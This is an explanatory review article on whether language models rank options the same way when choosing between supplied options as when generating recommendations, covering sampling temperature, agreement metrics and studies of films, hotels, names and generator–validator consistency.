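# Do language models express the same preferences when they rank options and when they generate recommendations?

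## Two ways of asking for a preference and how to test whether they agree

A user can ask a language model for a preference in two ways. In a discriminative framing, the user gives the model options to choose between, rank or score. For example, the user might show it two titles and ask, "Which of these two films do you prefer?" In a generative framing, such as "Recommend a film," the model produces an answer without a list of options.

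Developers use the discriminative framing when they employ models as LLM judges to score or compare outputs, usually those of other models. People who ask an assistant what to watch or buy mostly use the generative framing. Choices between pairs of options are much easier to collect and count than open-ended recommendations, but inferring a model's recommendations from those choices is sound only if both framings produce the same ranking of options.

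A request that uses the word "recommend" is still discriminative if it supplies the options. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) asked eight models the "prefer" question above about pairs of films. They also told four of those models that they were recommending a film to a general audience, and again gave them two titles to choose from.

### From token probabilities to an answer

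A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, describes the steps. The model uses its context, which includes the request and whatever it has already written, to compute a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. The decoder, the part of the software that picks tokens, selects one and adds it to the context. The cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

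Temperature controls how randomly the decoder picks. If z is a token's raw score and T is the temperature, then

probability of the token = exp(z / T) / (sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens)

Dividing the scores by the temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a temperature near 0 moves almost all the probability to the most likely token, and a very high temperature makes all tokens nearly equally likely. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling, so the ratio between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 30% rises from 2:1 to 4:1.

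Temperature 0 shows a model's most likely answer when the answer is a single letter, but it may not when the answer is longer, because the decoder picks the most likely next token at each step without comparing whole answers. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model answers *Casablanca* 25% of the time, *The Godfather* 16%, *The Matrix* 13% and *The Apartment* 11%, and all other titles are rare. At temperature 0 the model starts with "The", because titles beginning with that word total 40%, and ends up at *The Godfather*, although *Casablanca* was the most likely complete answer. Identical prompts can also get different answers at temperature 0 because, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, the way a provider's servers batch and compute requests can shift the probabilities slightly.

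Sampling settings are therefore as much a part of elicitation, the procedure for getting a preference from a model, as the question and the answer format.

### Four differences between the two requests

The criterion, the candidate set, the answer format and the random draw can all change between "Which of these two films do you prefer?" and "Recommend a film."

The criterion is what the question asks the model to judge by. "Prefer" refers to the model's own liking, while "recommend" implies a viewer the film should suit. A person who loves four-hour dramas can recommend a comedy to a stranger without contradicting herself. Rewording a question can also change the criterion unintentionally. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had a language model paraphrase "Which of these two names do you prefer?" to get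 50 versions. One of them ended "which one would you put first?", which turned a question about liking into one about sorting, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly answered with the name that comes first in the alphabet.

When a model chooses between a pair of options, both are in the prompt. An open request requires the model to recall candidates itself, so it can't recommend a film it doesn't recall, however often it would choose that film in a pair. Recall also has its own patterns. When Blumer and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for 200 names of fictional cities, it listed them in themed runs, with Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell in a row.

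Still, failure to recall an option does not explain every change of favourite. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, put short questions about 42 kinds of brand to 102 models at temperature 1. The models most often said Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand and Brooks when asked to recommend one. In a two-turn version, each model first made its recommendations and then answered "Which one would you pick?" In most cases, the model's list included the brand it usually named, but the model picked another. That brand appeared in 83% of the lists, and when it did, the model picked it 37% of the time, hardly more than the 30% expected from a random draw.

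Answer format is the shape of the reply, which can be a letter, a title, a paragraph, or a pointwise score (a number given to one option on its own). Position bias, the tendency to favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt, arises in the discriminative framing because only that framing supplies the options. Its size depends on the model. In the name comparisons by Blumer and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the name listed first 82% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini 51%. Free answers may not contain a single choice. In Parikh's two-turn version, 17% of replies ended in a list, a question back to the user or a refusal, and a researcher has to decide how to handle those.

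Sampling is also random above temperature 0, so the same request with the same options can produce a different answer on the next run. A choice between two options can depend on a single sampled token, whereas a written recommendation requires sampling many tokens, and each early token influences everything after it.

An experiment that lets all four vary can show little more than that the answers differ. Jee and Shaw's recommendation wording is informative because it changes the criterion but keeps the same kind of candidate set and the one-letter answer.

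### When a different answer is an inconsistency

Different answers to different questions are not necessarily inconsistent. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2023) reports that ChatGPT in September 2023 answered "what is 7+8?" with 15, but answered "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. One of those answers must be wrong, because the same fact settles both questions. No such fact settles which film is preferable, so calling a model's film preferences inconsistent requires a different justification.

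In research on human decisions, the principle that different ways of asking for a preference should agree is called procedure invariance. *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 2006) defines it as the requirement that strategically equivalent methods of eliciting a preference yield the same order of options. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* also discusses description invariance, which concerns how the options are worded. With films, we can test procedure invariance by asking for either a choice or a score, and description invariance by presenting each film by either its title or a plot summary. People violate both principles. For example, they violate procedure invariance when they choose one gamble and then put a higher price on the other.

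A model is inconsistent only if it gives different answers to equivalent questions. "Which do you prefer?" is equivalent to "Which do you like more?" but not to "Which would you recommend to a general audience?", so a model can answer the last question differently without being inconsistent. It is harder to say whether "Recommend me a film" is equivalent to "Which of these two would you recommend to me?", because the criterion is the same but the candidates differ. Suppose a model recommends film B in response to the first request, then recommends film A when shown both. This could count as a failure, because the model gave an answer that it ranks below another it could have given. It could also be acceptable, because the user asked for a good film rather than the best one, and B is a good film. That defence is weaker if the user asks for "the best" film.

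Researchers can avoid the argument by building the equivalence in. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) does so with *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026)

 offers, each of them an item with a listed price. Suppose a model, asked about two hotel offers separately, values one at $80 more than the other. Asked directly what compensation would make up the difference, it should say $80. Tests on flights, apartments and hotels with six models turned up persistent disagreement, mostly between the types of question, and a change of criterion is a poor excuse for it.

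A model can pass a coherence test such as transitivity (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and still order the options differently when the way of asking changes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the coherence of a model's investment choices from their invariance, meaning whether they stay the same when economically irrelevant features change. The main failures were of invariance.

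"Preference" here means a regularity in a model's outputs, with no claim about inner states. Jee and Shaw use the word in the same way. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use a somewhat stricter definition. They look for stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks, and have models carry out the tasks as well as rank them. On the weaker definition, a model can have one preference when choosing and another when recommending. This is consistent with Slovic's view that people often form their preferences during elicitation. The weaker definition leaves open how well a regularity found with one procedure predicts the results of another.

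### One set of strengths, two favourites

An invented example shows how the two framings can part ways while the criterion stays fixed. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to turn many pair choices into one ranking, which gives each option a strength s:

probability that A beats B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose films A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1. A beats B in 4/6, or 67%, of choices and beats C in 80%, while B beats C in 67%. On this evidence, A is the favourite.

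Now the user asks for a recommendation without supplying any titles. Suppose the chance of naming a film is proportional to its strength times its weight in free recall, and that these weights are 1, 8 and 4, perhaps because people write about B far more than about A. For simplicity, assume each title is a single token.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Recall weight | 1 | 8 | 4 |
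| Product | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Share of recommendations at temperature 1 | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| Product squared | 16 | 256 | 16 |
| Share of recommendations at temperature 0.5 | 6% | 89% | 6% |

The model names B two times out of three, but when choosing between A and B, it chooses A two times out of three. Lowering the temperature increases the conflict. At a temperature of 0.5, the model names B 89% of the time and chooses A over B 80% of the time. At 0, it always names B and always chooses A over B.

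These answers might mean that the model uses different standards for recommending and choosing, but recall or the format could also explain them. Giving the model all three titles and asking it to recommend one would help to tell these explanations apart. If recall was responsible, the model should favor A again. If it still recommends B, the different standards or the format are the more likely cause.

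Real models may not multiply preference strength by recall, and the two are probably not independent. Parikh had the base model of Tulu, an openly released system, complete sentences. It continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. The phrasing of a request can change which options a model recalls before it compares them.

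### Measuring agreement

Rerun agreement is how often a model gives the same answer when it gets the same prompt again. For the recommendations at temperature 1 above, two runs match with probability (16/24)² + (4/24)² + (4/24)² = 0.50. Some researchers instead report the share of answers that match the most common one, which is 67% here, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.

Rank correlation compares two orderings on a scale from -1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Kendall's tau compares the order of each pair of items. Between the orderings A, B, C and B, A, C, two pairs keep their order and one flips, so tau is (2 - 1)/3 = 0.33. Spearman's rho uses the squared differences in rank, which add up to 2 here, so rho is 1 - (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.50.

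Jaccard overlap compares lists with different members and ignores order. It divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across the two lists. Two lists of ten films with five in common have an overlap of 5/15 = 0.33.

These numbers are hard to use for comparing framings without the rerun agreement. In the three-film example, suppose the model also chooses from a supplied list of all three films in proportion to their strengths, picking A 57%, B 29% and C 14% of the time. Rerun agreement is then 43% for choosing and 50% for recommending. For independent runs, agreement between two framings cannot exceed the average of their rerun agreements, here 46%, and it reaches that average only when each option has the same probability under both framings. Agreement between choosing and recommending is 31%, which is 15 points below that maximum. Only those 15 points reflect a difference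 between the framings, because randomness alone would lower agreement from 100% to 46%.

The film experiment illustrates the same reasoning with real data. Jee and Shaw sent identical pairs ten times at temperature 0, and on average between 95.9% and 100% of a model's answers matched its majority answer. Complete rankings were less stable. Each model completed five separate runs of 4,000 choices, and the average rank correlation between runs was between 0.831 and 0.925, partly because each run selected its own pairs and shuffled their order. Rewording "prefer" as "like more" or "closer to your taste" gave correlations of 0.843 to 0.884 in the four models that received the rewordings. Rankings changed about as much between runs with the same wording, so these correlations are not evidence that the rewording had an effect. The general-audience wording gave correlations of 0.26 to 0.31, which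 are too low to be explained by rerun noise.

At higher temperatures, noise can account for most of the variation in outcomes. Blumer and colleagues ran their 50 wordings at temperature 1 and estimated how much of the variation came from each source. Depending on the model and the kind of item, wording accounted for 1% to 20%, and sampling and other residual noise accounted for 51% to 92%. They could not distinguish the effect of wording from noise when Gemini 3 Flash compared numbers or people's names, but the effect was clear when Claude Haiku 4.5 compared numbers.

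Low agreement can also occur when a model's favourite stays the same but its answers vary more. In Parikh's data, models gave their usual brand in 89% of answers when asked to name one, and that same brand in 57% of answers when asked to recommend one. A model that recommends Nike 57% of the time and spreads the rest over ten other brands still has Nike as its favourite. The most common answer across all models is better evidence of a real change. It differed between naming and recommending in 16 of the 42 categories, but in none between two halves of the naming runs.

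## Experiments that reword a choice between two options

Rewording a choice changes the question but keeps the two options and the short answer format. If the model's choices then change more than they do when the same prompt is rerun, neither recall of the options nor the answer format can be the cause.

### Film preferences under four wordings

Jee and Shaw designed their film experiment to separate critical from commercial success. They took 200 films from two lists, the top 1,000 of *They Shoot Pictures, Don't They?* (a website that combines critics' lists and ballots) and Box Office Mojo's ranking of films by worldwide revenue. Forty of the films appear on both lists, 80 only on the critics' list and 80 only on the revenue list. The films only on the critics' list are much less widely known, with a median of 26,432 user votes on the film database IMDb, against 312,582 for those only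 on the revenue list and about 1.24 million for those on both.

The eight models were a smaller and a larger model from each of four companies. Each made 20,000 choices at temperature 0, seeing only the films' titles and years in random order. Jee and Shaw first spread the pairs across all 200 films, then concentrated on films of similar strength and on the top quarter of the ranking. They averaged the fitted Bradley–Terry strengths over five runs.

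All eight models favoured the acclaimed-only films over the commercial-only films, and within each company the larger model did so more strongly:

| Company | Smaller model | Acclaimed film chosen | Larger model | Acclaimed film chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Nano | 70.3% | GPT-5.4 | 87.8% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Turbo | 66.3% | Qwen2.5-Plus | 79.7% |
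| Mistral | Mistral Small 3.2 | 77.1% | Mistral Large 3 | 84.1% |

These percentages probably understate the preference, because the later phases of sampling favoured close pairs. Films on both lists also beat commercial-only films in 77% to 91% of choices. They beat acclaimed-only films in 41% of choices with Mistral Large 3 and up to 61% with GPT-5.4 Nano. The highest-ranked films overall included *Spirited Away*, *The Godfather* and *Pather Panchali*, a Bengali film from 1955. *The Angry Birds Movie* and *Cars 2* were near the bottom.

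A film's reputation helped it more than its fame did. In a regression on list membership, era, number of IMDb votes and average IMDb rating, the rating was the strongest predictor of a film's strength, and the four together explained 54% of the variation. With era and votes held constant, films on only the acclaimed list ranked above films on both lists, the reverse of the raw order. An obscure film can therefore do well when the prompt names it and the model does not have to recall it.

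The choices were coherent enough to support a ranking. When a model changed its answer on a rerun, it was usually choosing between an acclaimed-only film and a film on both lists that had similar strengths. Jee and Shaw also counted cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Random choices would form cycles in 25% of trios, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The models' rates were between 3.8% and 12.7%. Choices simulated from the fitted Bradley–Terry strengths gave 16.1% to 19.9%, because Bradley–Terry treats a choice between two films of similar strength as close to a coin flip. Strengths fitted to four-fifths of the pairs predicted 69% to 83% of the remaining choices.

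The wording test covered only the four larger models. Their rankings under "prefer", "like more" and "closer to your taste" agreed about as well as reruns of one question (correlations of 0.84 to 0.88), but the general-audience rankings correlated with these at only 0.26 to 0.31. If film strengths follow a roughly normal distribution, two rankings with a correlation of 0.86 put a random pair of films in the same order about 84% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, this falls to 60%, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

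Random variation between reruns does not fully explain the gap. Noise lowers the observed correlation between two rankings to the true correlation times the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which rerun correlations estimate. If both reliabilities were 0.83, the lowest rerun correlation in the experiment, an observed correlation of 0.31 would imply a true correlation of 0.37. Each model produced only one ranking under the general-audience question, so the reliability of that ranking is unknown. Even if it were as low as 0.5, with the other still at 0.83, the corrected correlation would be below 0.5.

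The options and the answer format were unchanged, so the effect comes from the criterion and not from generation. The new question replaced "prefer" with "recommend" and also introduced an audience, and either change could have caused the effect. The audience seems more likely, because *Pather Panchali* would be a risky suggestion for a general audience however good it is. Asking "Which of these two films would you recommend?", with no audience named, would separate the effects of the two changes.

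Jee and Shaw cautiously conclude that if models can distinguish films they rate highly from films that suit a general audience, a preference for acclaimed films won't necessarily carry over into everyday recommendations. But many real requests, such as asking what is worth seeing, don't make clear which kind the user wants, and models could still respond with acclaimed films. The experiment did not include such requests.

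### Fifty wordings for numbers, names and cities

Blumer and colleagues tested many more wordings, using options that give a model much less to judge: 200 numbers below 1,000, 200 common American first names and 199 invented city names. They randomly paired each item with two others, presented each pair in both orders, and asked about it in 50 wordings, giving about 20,000 choices per model for each kind of item. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B, though there are no city results for Qwen. All ran at temperature 1 and answered with the chosen item instead of a letter.

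Even here the models had regular preferences. They picked the larger number in 70% to 79% of choices. They picked the name more common among babies born in 2020 in 65% to 75% of choices, and the name more common among babies born in 1960 in 34% to 42%. They picked the longer city name less than half the time. Temperature had little effect on these averages. When three of the models repeated the number and name choices at temperatures of 0.7 and 0.1, no average changed by more than about five percentage points.

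Position bias varied with the kind of item as well as the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first-listed option 82% of the time for names, 63% for numbers and 51% for cities. GPT-5 Mini was almost neutral for names but picked the first-listed city only 39% of the time. Presenting every pair in both orders stops this bias from favouring any particular item on average, but the individual choices are still unreliable. Given its 82% rate for names, Claude Haiku 4.5 could have picked the same name in both orders for at most 36% of pairs.

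To test the effect of wording, Blumer and colleagues calculated how often an item with a given feature won on each of the 50 questions. They then compared the spread in these win rates with the spread that sampling noise would produce. With 400 choices per question, a true rate of 50% would vary by about 2.5 points from question to question by chance. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the actual spread was larger than chance alone would produce for all 21 features they plotted.

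The evidence is less uniform across models. Of the 14 combinations of model and kind of item, nine gave strong evidence that wording affected the choice (p < 0.001) and three gave weaker evidence (p = 0.007 to 0.015). The two that gave no clear evidence were Gemini 3 Flash's choices between numbers and between names.

High consistency is weak evidence that a question has measured liking. Using an older dataset that covered every possible pair, Blumer and colleagues estimated how many choices one would have to discard before the rest fitted a single order. With numbers, "which one would you put first?" required discarding 0.2% of choices, while "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" required discarding a third. The most consistent answers came from the "put first" question, which Gemini 2.5 Flash had treated as a sorting task when it put names in alphabetical order.

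Several of the other wordings are also doubtful paraphrases of "prefer", such as which name the model would deem "more fitting", hold "in higher regard" or "most readily adopt". A name can be fitting without being likeable, so some of the measured effect of wording probably comes from a change of criterion, as in the film study, though a smaller one. This doesn't explain the whole effect, because "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" is a plain paraphrase and was still one of the two least consistent questions for names, with about 28% of choices discarded. Commands like this one also seemed to push Gemini 2.5 Flash towards the first-listed option.

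### Choosing from a list that a model wrote

The experiment with city names is closer to real use because a model generated the options. People often ask a model for a list of ideas and then ask it to pick the best one. Blumer and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a list of city names, and it grouped names on the same theme together. Gemini 3 Pro divided the list into 19 themes, including gemstones, medieval trades, chess, mythology, ancient cities and the worlds of the video game *The Sims 4*.

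The themes predicted later choices. Under nearly all 50 wordings, names from mythology, ancient cities and *The Sims 4* won more often than they would have if names had been assigned to themes at random. Names from medieval trades and chess lost more often. So the themes a model happens to produce at the first step affect which names can win at the second.

Blumer and colleagues describe this as a spillover from creating the list to comparing its items, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. In the comparison step, the model saw two names and a question but not the rest of the list, so the themes could affect its choice only through the names. The ancient cities include Rome, Troy and Sparta, while the medieval trades include Cartwright's Path and Shipwright's Harbor. The models tended to reject longer city names, and they might well have preferred Rome to Cartwright's Path even if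 a person had written the list.

The paper is inconsistent on whether models favour names that came earlier in the list. It says in one passage that they do, and in another that the Gemini models generally favour later themes, with a slight lean towards earlier names within a theme. The published win rates weakly support the second passage. The earlier name won 44% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 42% with Gemini 3 Flash, 49% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 48% with GPT-5 Mini, but none of these figures is significant after correction for the number of tests. For comparison, the earlier name won 51%, 57% and 53% of the time with three simulated judges that had random orders of preference.

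Themes could also explain the apparent lean towards later names. The three favoured themes all fall in the last third of the list, while trades and chess come in the middle. With a single list, we can't separate the effect of a name's theme from that of its position. The list also came from only one model. Blumer and colleagues note that newer models often organise long lists into themes too, but we don't know whether those models would produce the same themes or the same later preferences. Finding out would require several lists from several models, with the themes in different orders.

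### Two studies that report stability

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, conclude that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt. They tested nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In the main experiment, each model read a description of a traveller, a departure airport and a list of 300 American airports, then gave a probability for each destination the traveller might visit over the next year. The framing is discriminative, but the model gives a whole distribution instead of one choice.

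The study compared probability distributions over destinations by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions with no destination in common. Llama models of different sizes diverged by 0.36 to 0.50. The models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters gave the highest probability to the same destination for only 30% of the traveller descriptions. Changes to the prompt had smaller effects: 0.13 for including a description of the traveller, 0.26 for changing the traveller's education, 0.31 for replacing a regional departure airport with a hub, and 0.33 for changing the traveller's age.

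None of those changes is a paraphrase. A 20-year-old and a 70-year-old may well fly to different places, so ignoring age would make a model less useful without making it more consistent. Huang and colleagues also tested five paraphrases and found that summary measures of the distributions varied by 10.5% on average. This figure is on a different scale from the divergences, and two distributions can be equally spread out while favouring different airports.

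Rerun noise also weakens the comparison between models. Two answers from the smallest Llama model to the same prompt diverged by 0.48 on average, so its divergences of 0.47 and 0.50 from the larger versions may be mostly noise. The comparison between the two larger versions is more reliable because their own reruns diverged by only 0.17 and 0.15. They diverged from each other by 0.36, which is close to the effect of age, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty ranges overlap. The evidence supports a real difference between these two models, but not the claim that this difference is larger than the effect of every change to the prompt.

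A pilot test in the same study showed a much larger effect of answer format. Huang and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama model for a single destination from Indianapolis 300 times. It answered Chicago O'Hare every time at temperature 0.2 and 97% of the time at temperature 1. When the model wrote down probabilities instead, it spread them over about 35 airports, and the top five together received 58% at temperature 0.2 and 46% at temperature 1. These answers are compatible, since a person who flies to Chicago more than anywhere else also flies to other places. But the written probabilities do not match how often the model names each airport when asked for just one.

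Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, studied hotel bookings, where the options differ in price, review score and other listed attributes. Twenty-eight models chose between real New York hotels at temperature 0, with every task presented in both orders. Five small models had to be set aside because they took the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time. For the rest, Kireyev fitted a logit model to the choices between two hotels:

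probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(-(c + weighted differences between A and B)))

The constant c accounts for position bias, and the weights measure how much each attribute matters. Doubling all the weights makes a model choose its favoured option more consistently, so an option with a 73% chance of winning would then win 88% of the time, but the model would still trade price against quality at the same rate. Dividing the review weight by the price weight cancels this scaling. Kireyev converts that ratio into the amount a model would pay for one more point of review score, on a ten-point scale, at a nightly rate of $250.

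Kireyev then changed the format for six of the models. One version presented the hotels as structured data records (JSON), one listed price first, one told the model to book for a value-conscious client, and one let it reason in writing before answering. The amounts in dollars were:

| Model | Original | JSON | Price first | For a client | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 128 | 203 | 134 | 150 | 56 |
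| Gemma2 9B | 70 | 43 | 98 | 215 | 37 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 1,020 | no estimate | 1,406 | 1,063 | 147 |
| Gemma3 27B | 209 | 228 | 241 | 632 | not run |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 462 | 619 | 465 | 748 | 281 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 212 | 253 | 173 | 427 | 176 |

Kireyev concludes that format changes the strength of a model's preferences but not their direction. This is true of the signs of the weights. Better reviews always made a hotel more attractive, and higher prices made it less attractive in every case except Phi-4 Mini with JSON, where the price weight was too close to zero to estimate a dollar amount. The order of the models was also fairly stable, with rank correlations of at least 0.89 for the first three changes and 0.70 when the models reasoned first.

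But matching signs are a weak test, because a model would fail only if it preferred worse reviews or higher prices. The ratio better measures how a model balances price against quality, and it changed a great deal. Gemma2 9B's ratio tripled when it booked for a client, and Phi-4 Mini's fell by a factor of seven when it reasoned first. Sharpness alone cannot produce these changes, because it cancels out of the ratio. Kireyev acknowledges in an appendix that the preference itself changes in these two versions. Phi-4 Mini would pay $300 extra for a hotel with one more review point in one format but not in the other.

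### Why some preferences look more stable than others

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what is measured. Kireyev's data look stable if one counts signs, but not if one compares dollar amounts. A film ranking combines about 40 choices per film in each run, so many individual choices can change without much effect on the overall order. Blumer and colleagues looked at how often particular features won under each wording, which can reveal a shift too small to change a ranking. None of these measures is wrong, and the same model can show both a rank correlation of 0.85 and a statistically significant effect of wording.

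The effect of wording also depends on the subject matter, at least for some models. In Blumer and colleagues' experiments, wording accounted for 20% of the variation in Claude Haiku 4.5's choices between numbers, 16% for cities and 7% for names, although the questions differed only in the noun. For GPT-5 Mini, all three figures were between 7% and 10%. Hotels differ from all of these because a lower price and a better rating are reasons to choose one under almost any wording, while there is no comparable reason to choose 412 over 387.

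Domains with many near-ties, where the model is almost evenly split between two options, should look more sensitive to wording even if wording has the same underlying effect everywhere. This explanation is plausible, but these experiments leave it largely untested. If a new wording adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing A, A's share rises from 50% to 62% when the model was evenly split, but only from 95% to 97% when it already strongly favored A. At temperature 0, the same change in log-odds alters the answer only if it moves A's probability past 50%. The film reruns fit this explanation, since the answers that changed were mostly between films of similar strength. A direct test would first sort the pairs by how evenly the model splits between the options, then reword the question.

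Changing who the choice was for had large effects in two of the studies. Film rankings changed most when the question mentioned a general audience, and in PriceBench the price of a review point increased most when the model was booking for a client. Both changes altered the criterion, so neither result is evidence that the models fail to recognise synonyms. The results do suggest that a developer who infers recommendations from "Which do you prefer?" can misjudge what a model would recommend, even when the model doesn't have to recall the options.

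Rewording experiments detect this problem well because they keep the candidates fixed, but that also limits what they can show about recommendations. Jee and Shaw supplied *Pather Panchali* to every model. A ranking under the general-audience question can estimate how the film would fare against 199 others, but not whether any of the models would name it when a user simply asks for a film. Deployed shopping assistants raise the same difficulty, since they may search for products before comparing them. To test whether a model's own answer agrees with its judgments, an experimenter has to let the model answer first and then ask it to judge that answer.

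## Experiments that compare producing an answer with judging it

A model can act as a generator by writing an answer, and then as a validator by judging, in a separate prompt, whether that answer is right or better than an alternative. Li and colleagues call agreement between the answer and the judgment "generator–validator consistency."

In one of their tasks, the generator prompt gives the model a sentence such as "The economy is bad" and asks for a more humorous version. The model might reply that people are lighting fires with dollar bills. The validator prompt then shows both sentences and asks which is more humorous. If the model picks its own rewrite, it is consistent on that item. If it picks the original, either the rewrite was not funnier or the model misjudged it, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

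In Li and colleagues' humour and arithmetic tasks, a validator that always gives the same reply scores about 50%. In the humour task, they had the validator choose between A and B, with the rewrite in a random position. If they had simply asked whether the rewrite was more humorous and counted "yes" as consistent, a model that says yes to everything would have scored 100%. In arithmetic, they asked the generator for a correct answer and an incorrect one, and the validator had to accept the answer meant to be correct and reject the one meant to be wrong.

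In the choice between A and B, one option is always the model's own text, so a validator that favours its own writing, or the longer sentence, can score well without judging humour. Asking for less humorous rewrites as well would expose such a bias, because the validator would then have to pick the original to be consistent. Li and colleagues describe that version, but their rates for rewriting come from the choice between A and B.

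They ran these tests in June 2023 on three OpenAI models and one open model, Alpaca-30B:

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 95.3% | 89.6% | 86.9% | 79.9% |
| Rewriting in a given style | 94.3% | 92.6% | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Arithmetic | 75.6% | 67.7% | 84.4% | 53.9% |
| Arithmetic with planning | 62.0% | 66.0% | 60.0% | 50.2% |
| Staying in character | 52.0% | 79.6% | 68.0% | 49.0% |

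A low consistency rate can result from the generator's errors rather than the validator's. For the last task, the generator had to write in character, for example as a gun control advocate asked to list the benefits of the Second Amendment. The validator then had to say which of two characters was more likely to have written the text. In Li and colleagues' example, the generator praised the right to bear arms, and the validator correctly attributed the text to a supporter of that right. The pair counts as inconsistent because the generator did not stay in character.

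### Training a model to agree with itself

Li and colleagues also tried to raise consistency with a method they call consistency fine-tuning. They collected Alpaca-30B's answers and verdicts, discarded the pairs that disagreed, trained the model further on the rest, and repeated the process with the newly trained model. Nobody had to label any answer as right or wrong. Average consistency on six tasks rose from 65% to 94% in three rounds, whereas training on all the pairs left it at 63%.

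Consistency rose more than quality did. In arithmetic with planning, the share of correct answers rose from 44% to 63% after one round but fell back to 48% after three, while consistency kept rising, to 97%. In the rewriting task, consistency rose from 76% to 94% and the validator's accuracy from 75% to 85%. The validator came to favour the rewrites more often, although GPT-4 scored them about the same (0.89 before, 0.88 after).

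### Later models

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on nine models from 2024 and early 2025. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme (an imperfect rhyme), then judged in a separate prompt whether its text was an example. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The two answers disagreed in 32% of cases for GPT-4o, about 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini. These percentages are half the published scores, which use a scale where 1 means no better than chance.

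Reasoning models such as o3-mini seemed almost fully consistent on that test, but they were much less so on another in the same study. Each model wrote new questions related to a benchmark question it had answered correctly. It then wrote two answers to each new question, one meant to be correct and one meant to be slightly incorrect, and graded both. o3-mini's grades disagreed with what it had intended 33% of the time, and GPT-4o's did so 23% of the time. A model's consistency rate on one task therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, still less for recommendations.

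Agreement also did not guarantee competence. When Gemini 2.0 Flash had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 41% of the tasks that asked for an example meeting extra constraints.

### Comparing the order of all the candidates

*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares scores for a whole set of candidate answers, including those the model could have given but didn't. The generator score comes from the probability of the candidate's first token after a prompt such as "A poodle is a kind of". The validator score comes from the probability of "Yes" rather than "No" when the prompt asks whether a poodle is a mammal. If the model is consistent, the candidates with the highest generator scores should also have the highest validator scores.

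Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, often failed this test. It gave "fruit" the highest probability as a continuation of "Olives are a kind of", yet answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. It accepted that a poodle is a mammal, but gave "mammal" a much lower probability as a continuation than other answers it accepted with similar confidence.

RankAlign, the training method that gives the paper its name, adjusts the validator to follow the generator's order. It takes two candidates that the generator separates by a clear margin. If w is the likelier one and l the less likely, training minimises

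loss = -log σ(β × (log P(Yes for w) - log P(Yes for l)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(-x)), and β controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference. With β at 1, the expression inside the logarithm is P(Yes for w) / (P(Yes for w) + P(Yes for l)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the probabilities of "Yes" as strengths. Suppose the generator prefers "animal" to "mammal", but the validator says "Yes" to them with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. The loss is -log(0.3/0.9), or 1.10. If training swaps the two probabilities, the loss drops to 0.41.

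Rodriguez and colleagues tried this with Gemma-2-2B and two versions of Llama 3.2 3B on four tasks: naming the category a thing belongs to, finding a synonym that fits a sentence, predicting the last word of a passage, and answering trivia questions. The Pearson correlation between generator and validator scores rose by an average of 31.8 points, where 100 is a perfect correlation. Pearson correlation depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

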